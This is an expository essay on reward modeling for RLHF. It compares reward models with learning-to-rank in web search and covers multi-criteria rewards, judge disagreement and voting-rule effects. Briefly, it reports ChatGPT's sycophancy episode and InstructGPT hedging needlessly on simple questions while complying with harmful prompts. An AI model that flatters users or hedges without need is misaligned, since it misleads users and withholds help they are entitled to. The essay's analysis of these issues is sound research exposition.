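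They also identify two properties that make a reward model easier to learn. One is the margin, the typical gap between the scores of two responses. The other is connectivity, which measures how well the training pairs cover the distinctions that matter in later use. If two scoring functions agree on every training pair but disagree about the responses in the test, connectivity is zero and the data cannot reveal which function is right. To try this on real data, the group trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions, with another reward model supplying the correct answers:

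| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The first two datasets focus on safety and connect poorly to general instructions, so SHP performs better than they do despite its smaller margin. UltraFeedback has less connectivity than SHP but a larger margin, and it performs best. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of connectivity and margin, but connectivity alone can't explain the order of the first two rows.

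Connectivity depends on the set of test responses. A search engineer can sample this set from the pages already in the index, but a policy's responses change during training, so comparisons that covered them well at the start may cover them poorly by the end.

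## The assumption that one number can score a response

Even when training pairs cover the right responses, each pair records only which response the judge preferred. The judge has usually weighed several qualities, such as accuracy, tone and the risk of harm, but the reward model is trained to fit that choice with a single score. Pairwise ranking in web search also reduced several qualities to one score, though with less at stake.

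### Several criteria in one relevance judgment

In *Here or There*, Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008) asked six Microsoft employees to judge web pages for 51 queries. The guidelines told them to consider whether a page was on topic, how easy it was to find the relevant part, whether they trusted the site, and how likely the page was to match the intent behind the query. The judges combined these factors into one grade from bad to perfect or, in another part of the study, one choice between two pages, which took a median of under three seconds.

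Carterette and colleagues point out that choosing a grade gets harder as the number of factors grows. Comparing pages removes the need to define the grades, but the judge still has to decide how far a page's trustworthiness makes up for a weaker match to the topic.

One number was enough for search because a results page has only one first place. If a precise page on an unknown site competes with a vaguer page on a trusted one, the engine has to put one of them on top, however much information it has about their separate merits. A wrong choice also does little harm, since the other page is usually just below. An assistant normally shows only one response, so the user doesn't see the alternatives.

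### Search rankers with several objectives

Search engineers knew that a single notion of relevance had limits. For example, *Joint Relevance and Freshness Learning From Clickthroughs for News Search* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2012) describes a ranker built at Yahoo for news readers, who want articles that are both relevant and recent. The balance depends on the query. Someone searching for a country's name during a war probably wants the latest report, while someone searching for a trial summary may prefer an older, more complete article.

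Yahoo had previously asked editors to grade relevance and freshness separately, then used a fixed rule to lower the relevance grade of stale articles. Wang and colleagues found that the resulting grades matched users' clicks poorly for many queries. They replaced the rule with three models that they trained together. One scores an article's relevance ($S^R$), another scores its freshness ($S^F$), and a third looks at the query and sets a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The final score is

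$$Y = \alpha\, S^F + (1 - \alpha)\, S^R$$

The training data were 150,000 pairs in which users had clicked one article and skipped another. As in a ranking support vector machine, the goal was to score the clicked article at least 1 higher than the skipped one. Training alternated between adjusting the relevance and freshness models with the weights fixed and adjusting the weights with the models fixed.

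A simple linear ranker can't learn weights that depend on the query just by taking the query's features as extra inputs. Those features are the same for both articles, so they cancel when the ranker subtracts one score from the other. They affect the order only if they change the weights on the articles' own features.

The learned weights made sense. "Libya" and "nba draft 2011" were among the queries with the most weight on freshness, and "gas prices summer 2011" was among those with the least. The query "casey anthony trial" favored freshness, while "casey anthony trial summary" favored relevance. The weight on freshness averaged about 0.45, but the two scores were on different scales, so this doesn't mean freshness mattered less than relevance.

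The strongest competitor was GBRank, a pairwise ranker built from decision trees, which received the same features but produced a single score directly:

| Test | GBRank | Separate relevance and freshness models |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on shuffled results: precision of the first result | 0.388 | 0.397 |
| Clicks on shuffled results: average precision, top four | 0.622 | 0.658 |
| Editors' grades: precision of the first result | 0.987 | 0.951 |
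| Editors' grades: average precision, top three | 0.373 | 0.414 |

The new ranker did better on clicks but had mixed results on editors' grades. For the test on grades, Wang and colleagues had to combine the editors' two grades into one using the old fixed rule, so the test assumed a particular balance between freshness and relevance. They also chose each method's settings by its best result on the test data, which probably makes all the figures slightly optimistic.

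Other search researchers combined the criteria before training. Dai, Shokouhi and Davison (2011), in *Multi-Objective Optimization in Learning to Rank*, averaged the grades for freshness and relevance in several ways and trained a ranker on the results. The choice of average can change which page should come first, even when both criteria have equal weight:

| Type of average | Page with grades 5 and 1 | Page with grades 3 and 3 |
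|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | 1.67 | 3 |
| Geometric | 2.24 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 3 |
| Quadratic | 3.61 | 3 |

Dai and colleagues found that combining freshness and relevance grades helped more when the two tended to agree. The correlation between the grades was 0.91 for time-sensitive queries and 0.43 for others. In their simulations, when a ranker was already accurate and the criteria conflicted, training it on the combined grade made it worse on at least one criterion.

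A third approach ranked the criteria by priority. Svore, Volkovs and Burges (2011), in *Learning to Rank with Multiple Objective Functions*, put NDCG first and a measure based on clicks second. Their ranker significantly improved the click measure while leaving NDCG largely unchanged. It still learned from one measure that combined the two.

### InstructGPT's change of priorities

Ouyang and colleagues wanted InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but these aims conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. Judges who labeled the training data put helpfulness first, and the reward model learned that priority. In the final evaluations of the policy, judges put truthfulness and harmlessness first instead. The paper's reason was "since this is what we really care about".

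They did this knowingly, because putting harmlessness first during training would have meant deciding which requests the model should refuse. Different applications carry different risks, so they wanted developers to be able to adjust refusals when the model was in use. They also worried that a model trained to refuse would turn down innocent requests.

The resulting model followed most instructions, including harmful ones. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompts asked for respectful text, but its outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's when prompts asked for toxic text. A reward for helpfulness would be expected to produce this behavior, though the example responses judges wrote for the first stage of training probably reflected the same priorities.

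In the labeling interface, judges ranked the responses, rated each one's overall quality from 1 to 7, and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice. The reward model's loss used only the ranking.

A reward model that learns several criteria from one ranking can also overvalue one of them. Ouyang and colleagues had told judges to reward responses that acknowledged uncertainty. InstructGPT then hedged on simple questions, such as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. The researchers suspect that the reward model had learned the judges' preference for caution.

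### How hidden weights decide the order

Suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked drain with chemicals. Response A gives full instructions for a strong product but barely mentions the dangers. Response B suggests a milder product and explains what not to mix it with. A judge would give A 9 for helpfulness and 4 for safety, and B 6 for helpfulness and 8 for safety. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and safety has weight $1 - w$, the total scores are

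$$S_A = 9w + 4(1 - w) = 4 + 5w$$

$$S_B = 6w + 8(1 - w) = 8 - 2w$$

A comes out ahead when $w$ is greater than 4/7, or about 0.57.

| Weight on helpfulness | Score of A | Score of B | Bradley-Terry chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7.5 | 6.6 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 5.5 | 7.4 | 0.13 |

If the judge picks A, the training data records only that A won. With enough comparisons, training will find scores that reproduce most of the choices, and those scores will imply some relative weighting of helpfulness and safety. Nobody has to state that weighting, and it may reflect the judges' habits or disagreements as much as the developer's instructions. Because the data doesn't record the two criteria separately, a developer who later wants a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.7 can't change a setting in the reward model and has to have the judges label the pairs again.

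Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, estimated the weights behind a set of existing preferences. They used software tools and language models to score answers to open-ended questions on nine criteria. They then fitted a model that predicts the preferred answer from the differences between the two answers' scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{9} w_k (a_k - b_k)\Big)$$

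Here $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the scores of the two answers on criterion $k$. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum as the score. The sample had 5,074 comparisons, about 70% of them based on votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange.

Coherence had the largest weight (0.59), followed by completeness (0.41), while factuality had only 0.05. An answer that went from the bottom to the top of the five-point factuality scale would gain 0.21, about a third of the gain from one extra point for coherence. Training a reward model on such votes would do little to make it score a true answer above a well-organized false one.

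The weights call for some caution, though. The factuality scores came from an automatic tool, and a noisy measurement tends to get a smaller weight. Relevance had a negative weight (−0.31), perhaps because it overlaps with the other criteria. Jahan and colleagues suggest that long, overly detailed answers scored well on relevance but put readers off.

The weighted sum predicted 68% of the votes on unseen comparisons, almost as many as GPT-4o, a much larger model, which predicted 69%. Giving GPT-4o the definitions of the nine criteria raised its accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

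### Rules that a weighted sum cannot express

In a weighted sum, a gain on one criterion can make up for a loss on another. At equal weights, a one-point gain in helpfulness offsets a one-point loss of safety, and a large enough gain offsets any loss. A developer may instead want some harms to rule out a response, however helpful it is.

If safety and helpfulness are both scored from 0 to 10 in whole points, a developer can make safety always take priority by giving it more than ten times the weight of helpfulness. The smallest difference in safety then outweighs the largest possible difference in helpfulness. But this means that a useless response with a safety score of 10 beats an excellent one with a 9, even if that difference in safety is trivial. If helpfulness has no upper limit, no fixed weight is large enough to guarantee that safety takes priority.

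A single score can do better if it isn't a plain sum. The developer could subtract 100 points from any response that crosses a line. This gives the right order, which is all that a search engine or best-of-N sampling needs. But reinforcement learning maximizes the average score. Suppose one style of response earns 2 extra points for helpfulness but crosses the line 1% of the time. Its average gain is $2 - 0.01 \times 100 = 1$, so training favors it. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points would lower the violation rate at which the gain disappears from 2% to 0.2%, but no finite penalty would lower it to zero.

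The instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations contained a rule that fixed weights for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness can't reproduce. Judges were usually to prefer the more truthful and harmless response, but were to choose the other if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and little was at stake in the task. A reward model can account for the stakes because it reads the prompt and can score medical questions differently from requests for a poem. The words "much" and "slightly" are harder to account for because they allow preferences to form a cycle. A judge who follows the rule literally could move through a series of responses, each much more helpful and slightly less truthful than the one before, and end with one so untruthful that the first response beats it. No single score can represent that cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* explains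 that such cycles arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons.

In another set of instructions, for judging toxicity, plausibility mattered a great deal only up to a threshold. If all the responses were plausible continuations of a text, judges ranked them mainly by toxicity, even if the less toxic one was slightly less plausible.

### Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety

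One remedy is to train a separate reward model for each criterion. Meta did this for Llama 2, a family of language models that Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Llama 2*. One reward model learned from judgments of helpfulness and another from judgments of safety, because a single model may struggle to do both well when the two conflict. With $R_h$ as the helpfulness score and $R_s$ as the safety score, both between 0 and 1, the combined score was

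$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is marked as a safety prompt or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Touvron and colleagues then rescaled this score and subtracted the usual KL penalty. The policy therefore trained on one number, but that number was based on either the safety score or the helpfulness score, not their sum. If a response fell below the safety threshold, making it more helpful could not raise its score.

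The switch did not give safety absolute priority. On an ordinary prompt, an unsafe response scored 0.14 by the safety model would rank above a safe but useless response scored 0.05 by the helpfulness model. The rule also depended on how well the safety model detected harm. On Meta's safety test data, the threshold flagged 55% of the unsafe responses, and 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe.

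### Reward models with several attributes

A single reward model can also predict several scores. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (2024) predicts a response's helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and a weighted sum turns these into one reward. ArmoRM, a smaller model from the same year, predicts 19 attributes, and a second network sets the weights based on the prompt. Yahoo's news ranker similarly set the balance between freshness and relevance for each query.

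The two models perform well, but it is hard to tell from the published comparisons how much the separate attributes contribute. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists average results on four tests of reward models. ArmoRM, with 8 billion parameters, scores 69.2 and Nemotron scores 70.5, while a 27-billion-parameter reward model trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss scores 68.6. These differences in score could reflect the models' size and training data as well as their design.

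Because the developer can see the weights, they can lower the weight on verbosity if a policy has become too wordy, then train again without asking judges to relabel anything. But someone has to collect ratings for every attribute, and the list of attributes has to include the qualities that matter. Both models still combine the parts into one number before the policy trains on it.

### Checklists as rewards

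Another approach writes the criteria down for each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a model judge a checklist for a medical or scientific question. The judge decides whether the response meets each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items that it meets:

$$R(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets item $j$ and 0 otherwise. In another version, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives one overall grade, so the model judge again weighs the items internally.

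The formula makes the priorities explicit, but because it is a weighted sum, less important items can together outweigh the most important one. Suppose a user describes chest pain. Recommending emergency care has weight 1, explaining possible causes and asking about other symptoms each have weight 0.7, and plain language and suitable length each have weight 0.3. The weights add up to 3, so a response that meets every item except recommending emergency care gets 2/3, while one that recommends emergency care and meets none of the others gets 1/3.

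*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) includes a veto for such cases. If a response fails a critical item, it loses the reward for all the others, so the first response to the chest-pain question would get 0. The policy still receives one number, but the rule that produces it can now give some criteria priority over the rest. Because training averages the rewards, a policy that fails the critical item 1% of the time still loses only about 1% of its reward.

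Checklists seem most useful for setting priorities. A developer who writes one can give factuality a large weight even if Reddit voters gave it almost none. Checklists may do less to improve predictions of what people prefer, as the small gain from giving GPT-4o the nine criteria suggests.

### Scores as probability distributions

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces the single score with a probability for each whole number from 1 to 9. The reward model is a language model that reads the prompt and response, and the method takes the probabilities it gives to the nine digits as its next token. These are then rescaled to add up to 1. If $p_c(s)$ is the probability that the chosen response has score $s$, and $p_r(t)$ is the probability that the rejected response has score $t$, the chance that the chosen one has the higher score is

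$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_c(s) \sum_{t=1}^{s-1} p_r(t)$$

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability. In the continuous version of the method, the Bradley-Terry model is a special case in which every response's distribution has the same fixed shape and only its position changes.

A distribution can represent responses that a single score cannot tell apart. One response may have an even chance of deserving a 9 or a 1, perhaps because it is very useful but possibly dangerous, while another certainly deserves a 5. Both average 5. In its experiments, however, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* turns the distribution back into one number by taking the average:

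$$r(x, y) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} s \, p(s \mid x, y)$$

The two responses then get the same reward. Using the most likely score instead lowered the test results by 8.7% to 17.5%, largely because it produced many ties.

The distribution also covers only one scale, from bad to good. A wide spread could come from a conflict between helpfulness and safety, disagreement between judges, or the model's uncertainty, and the nine probabilities don't show which.

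The method improved accuracy. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on about 130,000 pairs averaged 74.2 on the four reward-model tests, and GPT-4o averaged 71.3. Training the same base model with the Bradley-Terry loss instead of the new one gave results 1.1 to 2.1 points lower. This comparison is more informative than the one with GPT-4o because it keeps the base model fixed.

An extra training step uses labels of good, normal and bad to tie the scores to absolute quality. It pushes good responses toward scores of 7 to 9, normal ones toward 4 to 6 and bad ones toward 1 to 3. On one of the tests, this cut the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 10.6% to 5.2%. It could also help with the free constant that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves for each prompt, because a score of 8 means roughly the same thing for every prompt. All these results measure how well the reward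 model judges fixed responses. The main experiments did not train a policy on the new scores.

### Whether training needs one number anyway

There is still a good argument for a single score. A policy has to make some responses more likely than others, so its training signal must eventually rank them. If A is more helpful and B is safer, two separate scores don't determine which one the learning algorithm should favor. Decision theory supports this argument. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a proof that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the average of a single number.

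Their continuity condition rules out absolute priorities. It requires that a small enough chance of the worst outcome is always worth accepting for a better result otherwise. Someone who refuses any chance of a certain harm, whatever the benefit, violates it. The theorem therefore applies to developers who would accept some risk of any harm for a large enough benefit, and some developers may not.

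The reply also leaves open when the criteria come together and who decides how. A developer can, for instance, train a policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm below a limit $d$. With $r$ as the helpfulness score and $c$ as the harm score, a common method looks for the policy $\pi$ and weight $\lambda$ that solve

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[c] - d)$$

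At each step the policy still learns from one number, $r - \lambda c$, but the weight $\lambda$ rises when average harm is above a limit and falls when it is below. The developer sets this limit instead of choosing the weight directly. Because the limit applies to the average, this method doesn't guarantee that every response is safe either.

The objection to a single score is strongest when judges combine the criteria before the data reach the reward model. With a separate score for each criterion, the developer can produce the same final number and can also check and change the weights.

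### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI described the effect of changing the weights of reward signals in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), after it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. Its reinforcement learning used several reward signals, and their relative weights shaped the model's behavior. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI did not publish the weights.

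According to the version of DeepSeek's R1 report that *Nature* published in September 2025, the reward in the last stage of training was a sum of terms for reasoning tasks, general requests and consistent use of one language. DeepSeek had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, but used only one of them for each general prompt, depending on the prompt's category. As with the prompts marked for safety in Llama 2, the criterion depended on the prompt, so the two scores did not have to be traded off within a single response.

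Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets out priorities in words. It generally places safety and ethics above helpfulness, but the model should weigh them together in an overall judgment. The exceptions are a short list of hard constraints, which limit what the model may do regardless of any benefit. The constitution doesn't explain how training turns either the overall judgment or the hard constraints into a reward.

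## The assumption that judges are interchangeable

Two judges can agree about how helpful and how safe each response is and still prefer different ones, because they weigh helpfulness and safety differently. The pairwise loss does not account for such differences. Web search relied on the same simplification, which search researchers tested about twenty years before anyone trained a reward model for a language model.

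### Disagreement among search judges

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs TREC, a series of workshops that compare search systems on the same documents and topics. Judges mark which documents are relevant to a topic, and a system scores well if it ranks those documents near the top. Usually one judge assesses each topic. Ellen Voorhees of NIST tested how much the choice of judge matters. She presented the study at a conference in 1998 and published it in full as *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000).

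For each of 48 topics, two more judges independently assessed up to 200 documents that the original judge had called relevant and 200 that the original judge had not. According to NIST, there were 14 judges in total. The judges disagreed a great deal, as measured by overlap, which is the number of documents both judges call relevant divided by the number at least one of them does. According to *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012), which reuses these data, the overlap with the original judge was 0.42 for one set of new judgments and 0.49 for the other. Extrapolating from the sample to all the judged documents lowers these figures to 0.30 and 0.35.

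Voorhees then ranked the competing systems many times, each time with a different mix of judges across the topics, and compared the rankings by Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs of systems in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs of systems}}$$

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and reversed ones have a tau of −1. NIST reports an average of 0.938, so about 97% of pairs of systems kept their order. With 33 systems, about 16 of the 528 pairs would change places. The systems' absolute scores changed with the judge, but the rankings stayed similar because a strict judge lowers every system's score on a topic, and averaging over 48 topics reduces much of the effect of one judge's peculiarities.

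In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees writes that this kind of testing assumes, among other things, that one set of judgments represents all users. She replies to critics that the tests are meant to compare systems, so disagreement among judges matters only if it changes the comparison.

Later studies found cases in which the choice of judges affects how systems are scored and ranked. In *Relevance assessment*, Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008) compared experts who had written the search topics, experts who had not, and people with no expertise in the task. System scores and rankings differed slightly but consistently between the three groups, and the researchers concluded that judges without expertise may not be able to replace the experts.

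Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated Voorhees's test on 43 questions from a 2019 collection, with eight academics as the new judges. With four grades of relevance instead of two, overlap was only 0.15, yet the average tau was 0.897. However, some recent rankers lost several places under the new judgments. Researchers had been using this collection to develop rankers for years, and Parry and colleagues warn that repeatedly improving a system against one set of judgments can fit it to the opinions of those judges.

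That warning applies directly to reward models, because RLHF by design optimizes a policy against one set of judgments. Voorhees's result is about which of two finished systems is better on average across topics, but a reward model compares two responses to a single prompt, so there is no averaging across topics to reduce the effect of differences between judges.

### How often judges prefer the same item

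The study by Carterette and colleagues is closer to reward modeling because its judges compared pairs directly. The tasks were grading single pages, choosing between two pages, and choosing with the option of a "definite" preference. Each task required at least two judges per query, and no judge could see the same query twice, so the study needed six. All six had judged web pages before, but they had not written the queries, most of which were vague or ambiguous.

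Carterette and colleagues found that when one judge preferred a page to another, a second judge made the same choice about 75% of the time. Agreement was about 66% when they inferred preferences from grades, assuming that a judge prefers the page with the higher grade. They used a coin flip to decide pairs with equal grades, and this affects the comparison. If judges would agree on more than about 80% of those pairs, inferred preferences would be more consistent than direct ones.

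The figures for InstructGPT are similar, although its roughly 40 contractors judged text on every sort of subject:

| Judges and task | Agreement between two judges |
|---|---|
| Six Microsoft employees, preferences inferred from grades | 66–67% |
| Six Microsoft employees, direct preferences between pages | 75–77% |
| OpenAI researchers, summaries | 73% |
| InstructGPT's training judges, responses | 72.6% |
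| InstructGPT's held-out judges, responses | 77.3% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because Microsoft's judges could also reject both pages as bad. Without those cases, their agreement on direct preferences rises to about 78%.

The held-out judges in the last row produced no training data. Ouyang and colleagues hired them to check whether InstructGPT suited only the people who had trained it. The held-out judges preferred its responses to GPT-3's about as often as the training judges did. This resembles Voorhees's result, where different judges also agreed on which system was better.

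Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether reward models could predict the choices of judges they had not trained on. They divided the training judges into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by judges they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by the other judges. Most of what the models learned from some judges therefore applied to others.

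The test covered a narrow range of judges, however. All five groups had passed the same screening, and OpenAI had selected people partly for how often they agreed with its researchers. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Most prompts asked for ordinary writing, brainstorming and answers to questions, so an average over all prompts can also hide a sharp split on the few about politics or religion.

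Most comparisons in InstructGPT's training data had only one judge each, to save money. If that judge chose response A, the data don't show whether colleagues would have chosen B. Search collections usually have one judge per topic too, but a results page can cover several meanings of a query. For example, judges in a study by Parry and colleagues could not tell whether the query "dog day afternoon meaning" was about the phrase or the film of that name, but a search engine can list pages about both.

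### Error or a lasting difference

An agreement rate of 73% is compatible with two very different situations. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of judgments favor A over B. Two judges agree if both pick A or both pick B, which happens with probability

$$p^2 + (1 - p)^2$$

This equals 0.726 when $p$ is about 0.84. Perhaps all judges share one standard and each picks A 84% of the time, making a mistake on the other occasions. Or perhaps 84% of judges always prefer A and 16% always prefer B:

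| | Random error | Lasting difference |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges agree | 73% | 73% |
| One judge, asked twice, gives the same answer | 73% | 100% |
| A's lead in the fitted scores | 1.6 | 1.6 |

If judges disagree because some of them make mistakes, a developer should collect more judgments and take the majority. A vote among three judges would then identify the better response 93% of the time, compared with 84% for a single judge. If they disagree because their preferences consistently differ, the same vote mostly removes the minority's preference from the data.

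In Carterette and colleagues' data, when one judge "definitely" preferred a page, a second judge chose the same page 81% to 87% of the time, compared with about 75% for ordinary preferences. Disagreement was more common on close pairs, as one would expect if the disagreements were errors.

Each judge's preferences were almost perfectly transitive, so the errors cannot have been independent from one comparison to the next. If every judge had made an independent mistake 15% of the time, which would produce 75% agreement, about one in eight sets of three pages would have formed a cycle. The procedure may explain part of the transitivity, because it kept the preferred page on screen for the next comparison. Still, the simplest reading is that each judge had a stable view of the pages, and that the views differed.

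A judge's stable view may reflect how they understood the request. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one of Parry and colleagues' judges imagined someone whose brother or sister had cerebral palsy and who wanted to know what to expect. The other judge rejected nearly every document, having imagined a reader who knew the medical terms and needed only the link between the two conditions. The two judges may have had the same values, and a sentence about who was asking would probably have removed much of their disagreement.

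Other differences between judges would remain however much context they were given. Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker (2020) observe in *Assessing top-k preferences* that preference judgments can reflect personal factors, such as a news reader's preference for articles that match their political views. Two people who understand a request for an article on abortion in the same way may still want different articles.

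*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* lists three causes of disagreement between judges in search, which are inattention, different ideas of relevance and different thresholds for relevance. It states that the share due to each is unknown.

In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined comparisons of assistant responses that several people had judged, and grouped the causes of disagreement into underspecified requests, response style, refusals and mistakes. Most of the disagreements came from causes such as vague requests and style, so it would be wrong to treat them as error.

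Meta's Community Alignment dataset (2025) was built to find lasting differences between populations and contains almost 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries. The researchers first surveyed 15,000 people and found that their preferences varied far more than the responses of 21 language models did. Both responses in an ordinary preference pair can therefore take the same position. Judges with opposite values then have nothing to disagree about, so high agreement is weak evidence that they share a standard. To avoid this, the dataset uses deliberately varied responses.

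### Why pairs may not reveal the groups

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that the groups of judges cannot in general be recovered from pairwise comparisons alone, and that rankings of at least three responses are needed.

Different populations of judges can produce the same pairwise results. For example, in one population, half the judges rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In a second, half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. In a third, every judge flips a coin for each comparison. In all three populations, each response wins half of its comparisons against each of the others. No number of separate pairs is enough to distinguish these populations, and a reward model gives all three responses equal scores in every case.

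Full rankings distinguish the populations, because the first always ranks B in the middle and the second always ranks A there. Knowing which judge made each comparison would also be enough in this example, provided each judge compared more than one pair. A judge in the first population who prefers A to B always prefers B to C, while one who flips coins does so only half the time. InstructGPT's judges ranked four to nine responses per prompt, so its raw data contained this kind of information, but the pairwise loss doesn't use it.

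### Which response wins when judges disagree

If judges have different preferences, fitting one score per response works like an election, and the loss function determines the voting rule. Suppose 60% of judges rank three responses x, y, z and 40% rank them y, z, x. A majority prefers x to both y and z, and everyone prefers y to z.

A response's Borda count is its average win rate against the other responses. If response x wins 60% of its comparisons with y and 60% with z, its Borda count is 0.6. If y wins 40% against x and 100% against z, its Borda count is 0.7, and z's is 0.2. Response y then ranks first, although x would beat either of the others in a direct vote.

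Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by their Borda counts. The theorem assumes that all pairs are equally common, data are unlimited, and the model can give each response any score.

The reason lies in the slope of the loss. Let $p_{ab}$ be the share of judges who prefer $a$ to $b$. Each comparison pushes $a$'s score up or down by the difference between the actual result and the predicted probability. At the best fit these pushes cancel, so for every response $a$

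$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(s_a - s_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} p_{ab}$$

The right side is $a$'s Borda count multiplied by the number of rivals. The left side is the same total as predicted by the scores. Adding $\sigma(0) = 1/2$ to it, as if $a$ also competed against itself, turns it into a sum over all responses:

$$\sum_{b} \sigma(s_a - s_b)$$

This sum increases with $s_a$ and has the same form for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

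For x, y and z, the best fit gives scores of 1.24, 1.55 and 0:

| Pair | Judges who prefer the first | Probability from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| x and z | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| y and z | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The reward model predicts that most judges prefer y to x, when most prefer x to y.

A developer who wants an assistant that few users dislike might choose y deliberately, because every judge ranks it first or second, while 40% rank x last. But y's victory depends on z. If the data contained only x and y, x would win. It would also win if the data contained all three but pairs of x and y were more than twice as common as each of the other pairs. Which of two good responses scores higher can therefore depend on how often a bad one appears in the comparisons, and developers seldom choose that frequency with voting in mind.

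Many developers keep only the majority choice for each pair, which also changes the voting rule. The training data would then show x beating both rivals every time, with no record of the 40% who put x last, and x would come first.

Judges can also change the result of a Borda count by answering strategically. If slightly more than a third of the judges who favor x pretended to like z better than y, y's Borda count would fall below 0.6 and x would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude more generally that judges can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. Contractors who follow instructions for pay have little reason to do so, but users who rate a public assistant and care how it discusses a political subject have more.

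### How strongly people care

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college to illustrate another problem. Its developer asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot give less information about the grant. This helps the majority slightly but does much more harm to the students who need the grant to afford college.

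Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and value the grant information at 0 and the other content at 0.1, while the remaining 20% value the grant information at 1 and the other content at 0. The grant information is worth more on average (0.2, compared with 0.08 for the other content), but the other content wins 80% of comparisons if each user reliably picks what they prefer. A reward model trained by least squares on users' numerical ratings would learn the average values and favor the grant information. However, people give such ratings less consistently than comparisons.

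Comparisons do carry some information about strength if people with a weak preference choose less consistently. Let every user follow their own Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(u_a - u_b)\big)$$

$u$ is the user's own value for each option, between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how reliably users pick the option they value more (it is unrelated to the KL penalty). With $\beta = 10$, high-income users pick the other content 73% of the time and low-income users almost never do, so it wins 58% of comparisons overall. With $\beta = 1$, high-income users are close to guessing and pick the other content 52% of the time, while low-income users pick it 27% of the time. Its overall share falls to 47%, and the more valuable option wins. Less reliable judges lead to the better result because their inconsistency shows how weakly the majority prefers the other content.

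Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang analyze this effect in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025). They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average value any policy could achieve to the average value of the trained policy. In the example with $\beta = 10$, the ratio is 0.2 to 0.08, or 2.5. They prove that when $\beta$ is large, no method that learns from such comparisons can guarantee a distortion below about $\beta/2$. Nash learning, which aims to train a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, achieves this bound. RLHF has a distortion of at least about $\beta$ even without a KL penalty. With the penalty, its distortion can grow exponentially in $\beta$ or have no limit, depending on which pairs the developer samples.

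These worst cases show that a reward model could serve users badly on average even if it were trained on perfect data from honest judges, though they don't show that ordinary reward models do.

### When everyone agrees and the reward model does not

When each response has a separate score, Borda counts at least preserve unanimous preferences. If all judges have consistent rankings and prefer A to B, then A wins at least as often as B against every other response and has the higher Borda count. This guarantee can fail for real reward models because they compute scores from features that responses share.

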